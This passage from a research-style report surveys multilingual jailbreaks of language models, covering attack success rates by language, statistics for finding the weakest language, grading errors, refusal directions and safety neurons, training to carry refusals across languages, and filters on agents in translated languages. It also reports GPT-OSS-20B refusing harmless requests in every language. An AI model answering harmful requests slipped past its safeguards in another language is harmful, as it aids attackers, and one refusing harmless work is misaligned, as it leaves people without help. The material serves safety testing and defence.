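Plain translation no longer works on some models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 26.8% in Belarusian and 2.8% in Amharic for the open model Olmo-32B, and zero in both languages for Qwen-27B. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B also had rates near zero, but it frequently refused harmless requests in every language. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found single translated requests ineffective against the commercial models tested. The effect of language may be less consistent when models work as agents on longer tasks. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu.

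### Where the weakest link lies

At least among the languages that Zhang and colleagues tested, Grok's weakest link is English, where attacks succeed most often and the answers are probably also the most useful to an attacker. Grok's developer should therefore improve refusals in English before paying for work in Bengali. For a model like the 2023 GPT-4, the weakest link was a language that the model could write but had hardly learned to refuse in. Zulu fitted that description, and Hmong would have too once GPT-4 could write it better.

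GPT-4o's results show that plain translated requests aren't enough to find the weakest link. Plain HarmBench requests succeeded between 3% and 8% of the time in all ten languages, but the prompt attack succeeded 82% of the time in Bengali and 5% in Turkish. A developer therefore has to look for the worst combination of language and attack, which takes many more tests than checking languages alone.

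Testing more combinations also makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a real weakness. On plain requests, GPT-4o gave the fewest harmful answers in German (6 out of 200) and the most in Bengali (16 out of 200), a difference of only 10.

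## How well the worst language can be measured

GPT-4o gave 6 harmful answers in German and 16 in Bengali, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the true rate had been 5.5% in all ten languages and the results had been independent, the gap between the highest and lowest counts would have averaged about 10. All ten languages shared the same 200 requests, which probably makes such gaps somewhat smaller. Thousands of prompts in every language would show whether the rates really differ, but someone has to translate the prompts and grade the answers, so developers also have to divide their testing effort among languages.

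### Why the highest rate is too high

Suppose that 79 languages, the number covered by the largest translation experiments, all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and that each is tested with 50 prompts. Each language then has a 3.8% chance of producing six or more harmful answers, which would be a measured rate of at least 12%. The chance that all 79 stay below six is 0.962<sup>79</sup>, or about 5%. The highest measured rate will therefore be 12% or more about 95% of the time, and it will average nearly 14%. A developer that believed this figure would pay for work in a language that is no weaker than the others.

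Adding prompts improves the measurement only slowly. With 500 prompts per language instead of 50, the worst language would still show about 7.5% on average, and the test would need 39,500 prompts instead of 3,950.

Retesting only the worst few languages on fresh prompts and discarding their first results takes fewer prompts. Those languages ranked worst partly because chance raised their measured rates, and using only the new results removes that bias. Retesting the worst five with 300 prompts each would take 1,500 prompts, and each measured rate would probably be within 2.5 percentage points of the true 5%. Reporting only the highest of the five new rates would bring back some of the bias, because that rate would average about 6.5%.

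Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it in leaderboards that rank AI models. They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's first score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average.

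They also developed a correction that needs no new tasks. A program draws many small random samples of the existing tasks, finds the top model in each, and measures how far its score there exceeds its score on the whole set. The average excess, rescaled to account for the smaller samples, estimates how much luck inflated the top score. This correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same method should work with languages in place of models, and it accounts for every language getting the same requests.

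Xu and colleagues recommend reporting groups of models that the data can't separate. On one coding benchmark, the leading group contained 13 of 173 models. A safety report could likewise list all the languages that are plausibly the worst.

### How many prompts a clean result takes

If a model answers 1% of prompts in a language unsafely, the chance that *n* prompts all get safe answers is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is 299, so ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 prompts, all answered safely. Testing 200 languages this way takes about 60,000 prompts.

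If all 200 languages pass, the developer can be equally confident about the whole set, because any language with a failure rate above 1% had at least a 95% chance of failing the test. But the test is so strict that even safe languages often fail it. A language with a true rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of completing 300 prompts without a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 prompts, or two in 628, gives the same confidence and fails fewer safe languages.

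Some current models have failure rates this low. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports rates of 0.1% in Armenian and 0.6% in Basque for the open model Qwen-27B on translated requests. A 50-prompt test in a language with a 0.6% rate would show no failures 74% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, a tester would need about 2,200 prompts in each language.

Those prompts should also be different requests. A tester learns less from ten answers to one request than from one answer to each of ten requests, because failures often depend on the particular request. If answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, 30 requests with ten answers each provide about as much information as 55 independent prompts. MultiJail has only 315 requests, so a test that used 300 of them would leave only 15 for a retest.

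Repeated answers also matter because attackers can try again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

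Collecting 10,000 answers to every request in 200 languages is impractical. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer is counted as one thousandth of an occurrence. The method needs only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

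Testing a request only once is probably least reliable in the languages that most need testing. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where the same request more often got a safe answer on one try and an unsafe answer on another.

### Screening first, then testing in depth

A developer can save most of the 60,000 prompts by testing in two stages. It first sends a few prompts in every language, then sends 300 fresh ones in each language that looks suspicious. With 50 prompts in the first stage, the chance of a follow-up depends on the true rate and on how many harmful answers count as suspicious:

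| Follow up after | True rate 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer | 39% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| Two harmful answers | 9% | 26% | 72% | 97% |

Suppose that 190 languages have a true rate of 1% and ten have a rate of 10%. If the developer follows up after two harmful answers, it will retest about 27 languages and use about 18,000 prompts in all. If it follows up after one, it will retest about 85 languages and use 35,500 prompts.

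The rule that requires less testing finds nearly all the languages with a 10% failure rate but misses more than a quarter of those with a 5% rate. Passing the screen also doesn't mean a language is safe, since 50 prompts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. A failure rate just under 6% may be acceptable for petty fraud but not for help with weapons.

With a stronger attack, the screen can need far fewer prompts. Under the prompt attack that Atil and colleagues used, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 82% of the time in Bengali and 5% of the time in Turkish. If two or more harmful answers flag a language, five prompts would flag Bengali more than 99% of the time and Turkish only about 2% of the time. But a developer would need to screen with several kinds of attack, because a model may resist one attack in a given language and be vulnerable to another.

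The developer can also skip languages in which the model is incompetent. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared 14 models' translation quality with their scores on nine benchmarks. For the model Phi-4, the typical correlation between the two was around 0.9. A translation test could therefore show, with little effort, in which languages a model's harmful answers might be useful, though not in which languages it refuses. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, which may be competent in languages that were previously safe to skip.

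### Letting results choose the next test

A developer can also choose the language of each prompt in turn, instead of using two fixed stages. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces many slot machines with unknown payouts. One common solution is to estimate the highest plausible failure rate in each language, given the results so far, and send the next prompt in the language where it is highest. A language then gets more prompts if the model has failed often in it or if few prompts have been sent in it.

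A tester who checks the results after every prompt and stops as soon as they look bad will eventually find a language that looks weak only by chance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system is worse than some standard. If the system meets the standard, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however they choose their bets and whenever they stop.

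For example, suppose the standard allows a harmful-answer rate of at most 5% in every language, and the auditor bets on a rate of 15%. The bet multiplies their money by 0.15/0.05, or 3, after each harmful answer and by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89, after each safe one. Six harmful answers in the first 38 prompts would bring them to 20.7 units, enough to conclude that some language fails the standard. The auditor can switch languages at any point and carry their money over.

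In simulations, adaptive auditors found weaknesses far more often than auditors who sampled every group evenly, and the latter often passed flawed systems. Zhou and colleagues point out that passing a weak audit shows only that this auditor found nothing. In a test on real medical notes, an AI system's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information. The adaptive auditor was not told the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

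Adaptive testing has two drawbacks, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks. It takes longer because tests have to run in sequence, and models given different tests are harder to compare. Both problems could be serious in multilingual testing if each round has to wait for translators and native-speaking graders. Testing in a few large batches would avoid much of the delay.

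A developer should also check what an adaptive method is designed to estimate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divides a grading budget among groups of questions to estimate the average as precisely as possible. Neyman's rule allocates tests to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. If languages are weighted by number of speakers, a language such as Tesh, from the first example, would get very few prompts, however unsafe the model was in it.

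### Predicting results in untested languages

Even a screen of 200 languages leaves out thousands. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their statistical model could predict safety results in a language after they removed all of that language's data. Given one safe and one unsafe result, the statistical model assigned the unsafe one a higher risk 87.5% of the time. But without data from the language, its predictions have to rely mainly on how safe the AI model is in general and how difficult the request is. They can therefore identify risky requests, but not a language in which that AI model is unusually weak.

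Research on mathematical ability has found the same limit. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave open models equivalent school maths problems in 15 languages. They could predict a model's score in an unseen language to within 6.0 percentage points from the language's resource level, its grammatical distance from English, the model's size and its use of reasoning. Adding results from ten problem templates in that language reduced the error to 4.19 points. Their analysis explained 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the differences in how particular models did in particular languages.

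A developer looking for its own model's weakest language needs to predict exactly those remaining differences. An error of 4 points would also be too large when most attack success rates are below 5%. Prediction is therefore more useful for deciding where to test first than for declaring a language safe.

A safety screen could also test a representative sample of languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues selected languages from many families, plus a series of Germanic languages ranging from Icelandic, with about 300,000 speakers, to English. This let them separate the effect of resources from that of language family. A safety screen could follow the same plan and add languages from families where earlier models failed. This sample would show how safety varies with resources and family, but it could still leave out the worst language.

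### Whether a harmful answer is useful

To estimate the attacker's gain, a tester has to grade usefulness as well as refusal. StrongREJECT, the 2024 test by Souly and colleagues, does both. A judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is on a scale of 1 to 5. If *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is:

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

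A refusal scores 0. An answer with ratings of 2 and 3 scores 0.375, and one with two ratings of 5 scores 1. The average score over all requests roughly measures the attacker's gain.

The way a test identifies successful attacks makes a large difference in low-resource languages. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* examined 50 answers that the small model Vicuna gave to translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A test that only looks for refusals would count all 31 as successful attacks.

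A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few graders can check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked their answers, and found that accuracy fell by up to 92%.

Stronger models lose much less of their capability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's models and measured their scores on five scientific benchmarks, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. They recommend that safety arguments for leading models should not assume that a jailbreak makes answers much worse.

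Most of these jailbreaks used ciphers and none was a plain translation, so the percentages don't carry over to Hausa or Zulu. But part of the explanation may apply to those languages. Models that could decode the ciphers mostly kept their accuracy, and a model that reads Hausa well should similarly lose little accuracy when someone attacks it in Hausa.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave relevant answers about 80% of the time in low-resource languages and almost 100% of the time in high-resource ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 for linguistic quality in ten African languages, which suggests that a strong current model loses fairly little linguistic quality in these languages, though fluent answers may still be inaccurate. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that larger size and reasoning both narrowed the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages. The loss may still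 be large for smaller models and for languages with almost no digital text.

A developer could measure the usefulness of a model's answers more directly by asking it difficult but harmless questions from the same field in every language the developer screens. If the model answers 80% correctly in English and 60% in Hausa, its Hausa answers have a usefulness of about 0.75 relative to English. An attack success rate of 20% in Hausa would then give a gain of 0.15 (0.20 × 0.75).

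### Errors in translation and grading

Testing more prompts reduces the effect of chance, but not errors that push every result in the same direction. Bad translations can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. They raise it when a harmful request becomes innocent in translation and the model answers it, but the judge still counts any answer as unsafe, as with some Bengali requests in MultiJail. If the judge is given only the translation, it counts the answer as safe, which can lower the rate because the test has missed a chance to find a real failure.

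Discarding bad translations can itself bias a test set. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of English requests into Chinese and Spanish, then had a model check whether each version kept its meaning. Of the 17 requests about chemical or biological harm that reached this stage, only 3 survived, and the checker had often returned no verdict on the others. It also rejected 24 unaltered English copyright requests. A developer that filtered its test set this way could end up with few of the most dangerous requests.

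Limits on answer length can also distort the results. In the same study, an early limit cut off 10% of one model's answers and affected some mixtures of languages more than others. Many low-resource languages need more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to express the same content, so a fixed limit could cut off harmful answers in those languages before they become useful, making the rate look too low.

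Model judges make two kinds of error, and their combined effect depends on the true rate. If a judge catches a share *s* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a true rate of *p* appears as *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Suppose that a judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, but that in Hmong it catches 80% and wrongly flags 6%:

| True rate in both languages | Measured in English | Measured in Hmong |
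|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| 40% | 38.6% | 35.6% |

When few answers are harmful, most of the judge's errors are false alarms, and Hmong looks much less safe than English. When many are harmful, missed harm matters more, and Hmong looks slightly safer than English. A developer that knows both error rates can recover the true rate of harmful answers as (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *f* is the share of safe answers the judge wrongly flags and *s* is the share of harmful answers it catches. Without this correction, the developer may spend its budget on the language the judge grades least accurately.

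Model judges seem to be less reliable outside English. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, kappa between GPT-5.2 and the human graders averaged 0.96 in English and was 0.80 to 0.83 across all ten languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked GPT-4o's grades in 12 South Asian languages, and kappa was about 0.64. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 papers, reports that many researchers don't check their model judges at all. It also warns that these judges often overrate the quality of text in low-resource languages, which would make harmful answers look more useful than they are.

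The direction of the error may depend on the judge's size. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters that monitor the actions of AI agents. After the researchers translated users' requests, some filters with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) missed more attacks, by up to 7.4 percentage points in Amharic. Larger filters mostly blocked more harmless actions. If judges behave similarly, small ones would make weak languages look too safe, and large ones would make them look too dangerous.

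*Minionese* (2026) translated answers into English before grading them, which lets the judge work in its best language. But the translation may make a clumsy answer fluent, or lose the detail that made it harmful. The paper also counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, which tends to raise the success rate.

Native speakers can correct many of these errors without reading everything. In the Hmong example with a true rate of 2%, the judge would flag about 22 of 300 answers. A Hmong speaker could read all 22 and remove the false alarms in an afternoon. Finding the harm the judge missed takes longer, because it could be anywhere among the other 278 answers. If the speaker read 100 of those and found nothing harmful, up to about 3% of the 278 could still be harmful.

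## Experiments on carrying refusal training across languages

Once tests have shown which languages have weak safeguards, a developer has to decide how many of them to train in. If each language has its own safeguards, every weak one needs its own training, and the work grows with the number of languages, as in the weakest-link game. If all languages depend on one mechanism inside the model, training in a few could protect the rest.

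Researchers have looked inside models for a mechanism that carries refusal across languages, and have trained models in some languages and tested them in others. They used open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, partly because they needed access to the internals. Larger commercial models may share more between languages, so the results are a better guide to how transfer works than to how much transfer a leading developer would get.

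### The harm signal in low-resource languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tries to distinguish these cases in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

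A model represents a request as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, and they could score any new request by how far its activations lie along it. Refusal depends on this direction. When the researchers erased it, Qwen2.5 7B refused almost no harmful requests in the high-resource languages, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each refused fewer than 15%.

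The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected by chance. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, often too low to produce a refusal.

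The researchers then built a fix that leaves the model's weights alone. A small classifier, calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language, reads the activations for each request. If it labels the request harmful, the system adds the harm direction to the activations, and otherwise it removes the direction. These are the refusal rates for harmful requests before and after:

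| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% → 56.6% | 86.2% → 96.7% | 38.6% → 53.7% |
| Amharic | 4.4% → 32.2% | 72.7% → 91.6% | 9.8% → 32.3% |
| Burmese | 29.5% → 51.0% | 54.9% → 85.1% | 40.2% → 46.7% |
| Khmer | 31.1% → 74.3% | 74.3% → 90.9% | 44.8% → 58.2% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% → 74.7% | 67.0% → 90.2% | 40.9% → 64.2% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% → 87.2% | 66.6% → 90.4% | 20.8% → 32.7% |

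The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, but Qwen and Llama still failed to refuse about two-thirds of those in Amharic. The test counted only refusals, so some of those answers may have been too poor to help an attacker. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7% on average, but the increase was much larger in some languages. In Sinhala, Qwen's rate rose from 11.6% to 25.6%.

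The fix does not appear to reduce ordinary ability, though the evidence is weak. On a general-knowledge test in four of the six languages, each model's average score stayed the same or rose by up to 0.6 points. But the models had scored only 23 to 35% before the fix, and guessing gives 25% on the test's four-option questions, so they had little knowledge in these languages to lose.

The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. In Gemma, 94% of them occurred because the classifier missed the harm. Qwen often failed to refuse even when the classifier caught the harm. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but more than half of all harmful requests were flagged and given the extra push toward refusal and still weren't refused. A weak harm signal can't be the only problem in that language.

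### Whether languages share one representation of harm

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them to fit local culture. The researchers calculated a harm direction in the same way, but from English alone. Writing *r*(en) for that direction and *r*(*l*) for the same difference in another language, they measured how much of the English signal the language retains:

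retained share = *r*(en) · *r*(*l*) / *r*(en) · *r*(en)

A share of 100% means harm moves the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. A negative share means it moves them the other way. In the main results, the share for translated requests was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of language and model, and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests for local culture changed the shares by only a few percentage points. Oppong and colleagues conclude that no single representation of harm is common to English and these languages.

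Most of this is compatible with the other study because the two measure different things. Suppose harmful requests score 10 points higher than harmless ones in English but only 0.6 points higher in Twi, so the retained share is 6%. If Twi scores typically vary by only 0.2 points around each group's average, a harmful request will still outscore a harmless one about 98% of the time. Both papers find a much weaker signal in low-resource languages, and Oppong and colleagues also suggest that models encode the harmful meaning without passing it on to whatever produces refusals.

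The negative shares conflict with *Low-Resource Safety Failures*, which reports good separation in Amharic for models from the same Qwen and Llama families. If harmful requests in Amharic score lower on average than harmless ones, the direction should tend to sort them the wrong way round. One possible reason for the conflict is that that paper derived its direction from ten languages, which may have averaged out features specific to English. Erasing this pooled direction reduced refusals more than erasing the English one in two of the three models. The papers also used different requests and, in Llama, probably different layers. Applying both measures to the same requests would show which difference matters.

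The experiment that added and erased the direction gives stronger evidence that the direction affects behaviour, since Oppong and colleagues only observed correlations. But it did not include Twi or Hausa, so it doesn't show that the fix would work in those languages.

### Shared neurons and pathways

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual neurons that produce refusals. They defined a safety neuron as one that ranks among the 3% most influential in its layer for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. Switching these neurons off in Llama 3.1 8B raised the average attack success rate on translated AdvBench requests from 30% to 67%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by about one percentage point.

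They then switched off only the safety neurons that each language shares with English. Outside English, the rate rose from 34% to 41%. This is a much smaller collapse than the earlier one, though they describe the two as comparable. In this model, the shared neurons seem to account for only part of the safeguards in other languages.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, found more sharing between languages in pathways, the links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. Disabling the pathways shared with English raised the rate from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B. Disabling all of a language's safety pathways raised Qwen's rate only to 83%. The exact figures deserve some caution, because it is odd for disabling the whole set to do less harm than disabling part of it.

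*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that high-resource languages have many safety neurons in common, while low-resource languages share fewer with English and with one another. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but the effect was uneven. The languages that most need transfer may therefore have the fewest safety neurons in common with other languages.

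### What the training methods change

The main methods for extending refusals to other languages all use a model's behaviour in English as the standard, but they differ in what they adjust to meet it.

**Reward-gap optimisation.** In ordinary preference training, a developer shows the model a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request and trains it to favour the safe one. The reward gap is how strongly the model prefers the safe reply. *MPO* (2025), short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, uses the model's own gap in English as the target for its gap in other languages. The method therefore depends less on the quality of the data in each language, which tends to be uneven. The paper reports larger gaps in every language than standard preference training produced.

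*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a harmful request in Javanese and in English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Javanese. The student receives only the Javanese request and learns to predict the same words as the teacher. Training puts more weight on words where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs, which tend to be the words of a refusal. The method needs translated requests but no written replies. Qin and colleagues estimate that generating replies for preference training would have cost $1,200.

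When the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of English reasoning, Llama 3 8B's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 48% to 19%, which is below chance. For Qwen3 8B, a teacher working in Chinese did almost as well as one working in English, so the method doesn't depend on English.

**Sparse weight editing.** Liang and colleagues calculate a change to the weights of the safety neurons directly, with no training run. They look for the change Δ*W* that minimises

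‖*X*Δ*W* − *D*‖² + *γ*‖*H*Δ*W*‖² + *λ*‖Δ*W*‖²

Here *X* contains the inputs to the neurons for harmful requests in the weaker languages, and *H* contains the inputs for harmless requests. *D* is the difference between the neurons' activity in the weaker languages and the target activity taken from English. The formula favours edits that close this difference, and penalises edits that change how harmless requests are handled or that are large. The constants *γ* and *λ* set the strength of the two penalties. A further limit on the edit's complexity keeps it from overfitting a small set of examples.

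**Training selected neurons or pathways.** Zhang, Xie and colleagues train on 802 harmful English requests with safe replies, plus translations, but update only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model. Miao and colleagues do the same with the English safety pathways. Both methods aim to make harmful requests in other languages activate more of the parts of the model that already produce refusals in English. Restricting the update also protects the model's other abilities. Training all of Gemma 2 9B on such data cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 79% to 13%, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79%.

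### Results in languages left out of training

Qin and colleagues trained models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in those four languages and six others. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail for the untrained model, ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies, MPO, and the version of self-distillation in which the teacher writes the replies:

| Model and method | Average of ten languages | Bengali (trained) | Swahili (left out) | Javanese (left out) |
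|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 21.7% | 22.2% | 94.9% | 19.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.1% | 8.9% | 96.2% | 35.9% |
| MPO | 12.4% | 10.8% | 72.4% | 22.9% |
| Self-distillation | 9.9% | 4.8% | 63.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 21.2% | 14.0% | 69.5% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.5% | 1.6% | 50.8% | 6.3% |
| MPO | 11.8% | 22.2% | 14.9% | 22.2% |
| Self-distillation | 2.9% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 11.1% |

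On Llama, self-distillation transferred well. Its worst language was Javanese at 11.1%, and a version in which the student writes the replies brought the worst language down to 5.1%. Fine-tuning had a lower average than MPO but a far higher worst-language rate, so the two measures rank these methods in opposite orders. (The MPO figures come from a paper proposing a rival method. On a newer Llama model, Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that MPO reduced the Bengali rate from 66% to 12%.)

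Qwen's high attack success rate in Swahili may not be very dangerous, because Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks. After self-distillation, 57.1% of the Swahili answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. Javanese is probably more useful to an attacker, since the attack success rate there barely moved. In the other four languages left out of training (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai), the rate fell from between 9 and 14% to below 3%. The training therefore carried over almost completely to the languages Qwen knows well, but hardly at all to Javanese, where it was most needed.

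Fine-tuning nearly doubled Qwen's Javanese rate, even though the average over all ten languages improved. A developer looking only at the average would have released that model as safer.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested transfer by leaving out one language at a time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the others and measured the rate in the missing one. The paper's tables disagree about which of the untrained model's rates belong to which of its two benchmarks, but averaging over both avoids the problem:

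| Language left out | Untrained | Trained in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 16% | 5% |
| Afrikaans | 23% | 3% |
| Korean | 30% | 6% |
| Nepali | 41% | 10% |
| Bengali | 69% | 14% |

Miao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Gemma 2 9B. On MultiJail, the average rate in five languages left out of training fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali again had the worst result, with its rate falling only from 13.0% to 7.3%. When their training included Bengali, the rate ended at 4.1%, although that test started at a higher rate, 20.3%.

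Their comparison of methods on Llama 3.1 8B is another case where the average obscures the result for the worst language. Training pathways gave an average of 4.6% over five languages, against 5.3% for training neurons, but the worst-language rates were 10.8% and 10.0%, respectively. The gap between those worst-language rates is two or three requests out of 315, so neither method is clearly better for a developer concerned about attackers.

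Liang and colleagues translated the data for their edit into all eight test languages, so their results can't show transfer to new languages. They call the test "zero-shot" because the requests were new. In Qwen2.5 7B, the edit reduced the average rate from 11% to 5% and the Bengali rate from 31% to 19%. In two small Llama models, it made responses in Hebrew slightly less safe. Combining the edit with MPO worked much better on Qwen2.5 7B, where the average rate was about 1% and the highest rate for any language was 3.5%.

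Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the model and benchmark have the same names. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for the Bengali requests in MultiJail is 66% in one paper and 50% in another. A difference of a few percentage points between methods means little unless the same team tested both.

### Training for the worst language

Self-distillation, weight editing, and neuron and pathway training all minimise a total or average error over their examples. An error in a language with few examples then counts for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a general machine-learning method, instead minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. With languages as the groups, *θ* as the model's weights and *L*(*l*, *θ*) as the error in language *l*, the goal is:

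minimise over *θ* the largest *L*(*l*, *θ*)

In practice, the training program keeps increasing the weight on the languages with the largest errors. This applies the Rawlsian principle to training. It would stop a model from improving its average at the expense of Javanese, but only if Javanese was in the training data, because the program can't measure errors in a language the developer left out.

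The language with the largest error also isn't always the most dangerous. For Qwen3 8B, a training program that counted invalid answers as errors would focus on Swahili, where few answers were useful to an attacker. It could also focus on the language with the worst translations, because errors there would stay high however long training continued. To limit the attacker's gain, a developer could multiply each language's error by the usefulness of the model's answers in that language, and exclude requests that native speakers judge to be mistranslated.

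### What one more language is worth

Training only in English can backfire, and adding the first few other languages can prevent this. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained the safety neurons only on English data, the average rate of harmful responses to AdvBench requests fell from 30% to 7% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 8% to 43% in Gemma 2 9B. When they included translated data, both rates ended below 1%.

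Later additions matter less on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, training in other languages reduced the Bengali rate from 69% to 14%, and adding Bengali reduced it further, to about 3%. The other languages supplied about five-sixths of the improvement. For Korean, the corresponding rates were 30%, 6% and 2%. This transfer exceeds the one-half assumed in the earlier budget example, but here several languages contributed at once.

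An attacker can choose whichever language is least safe after training. Suppose a developer has trained in every major language except Afrikaans and Bengali, where the rates of unsafe answers are 3% and 14%, as in the leave-one-out tests. If no other language is above 5% and answers are equally useful in every language, adding Afrikaans does nothing to stop the attacker, who can still use Bengali. Adding Bengali cuts the highest rate from 14% to at most 5%. The value of adding a language therefore depends on how unsafe it still is after training in the others, which may have little to do with how unsafe it was at the start. Afrikaans was less safe than Thai before training, but safer after training in the other languages.

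With transfer, fewer languages need their own data, but a developer still has to test to find out which ones do. Testing may cost more than the training. At the earlier guess of $19 an hour and ten requests an hour, the 64 examples that calibrate the harm classifier would cost about $120 per language, and the 300 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate above 1% would cost $570. For 200 languages, the totals are about $24,000 and $114,000.

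Even the $120 may be unnecessary for some models. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked about as well in the other five, with an average F1 score of 91% in both cases. In Llama, the score fell from 80% to 63% when the classifier was applied to a language it wasn't calibrated on. Without any low-resource examples, the fix made Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

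Adding a language can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data in a new language weakened its safeguards. In another study they reviewed, a multilingual model learned refusals from a stronger model's replies, and attacks became up to 16.6 percentage points more successful until the researchers removed ambiguous refusals from the data. Developers therefore need to retest the languages they didn't train in whenever they add a new one.

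## Experiments with filters and translation into English

A developer has to repeat safety training for every new model, but a filter sits outside the model and can protect several at once. If one filter worked equally well in every language, the developer would not need to build separate safeguards for each language. The developer could train such a filter on many languages, or translate every message into English and check the translation with an English filter.

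### Thirteen languages for a hundred

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tested whether training in a few well-chosen languages can protect a hundred. They started from XLM-R, a small model that had already learned to represent text in 100 languages, and chose the training languages in four steps:

1. They used translation programs to put the MultiJail requests into all 100 languages.
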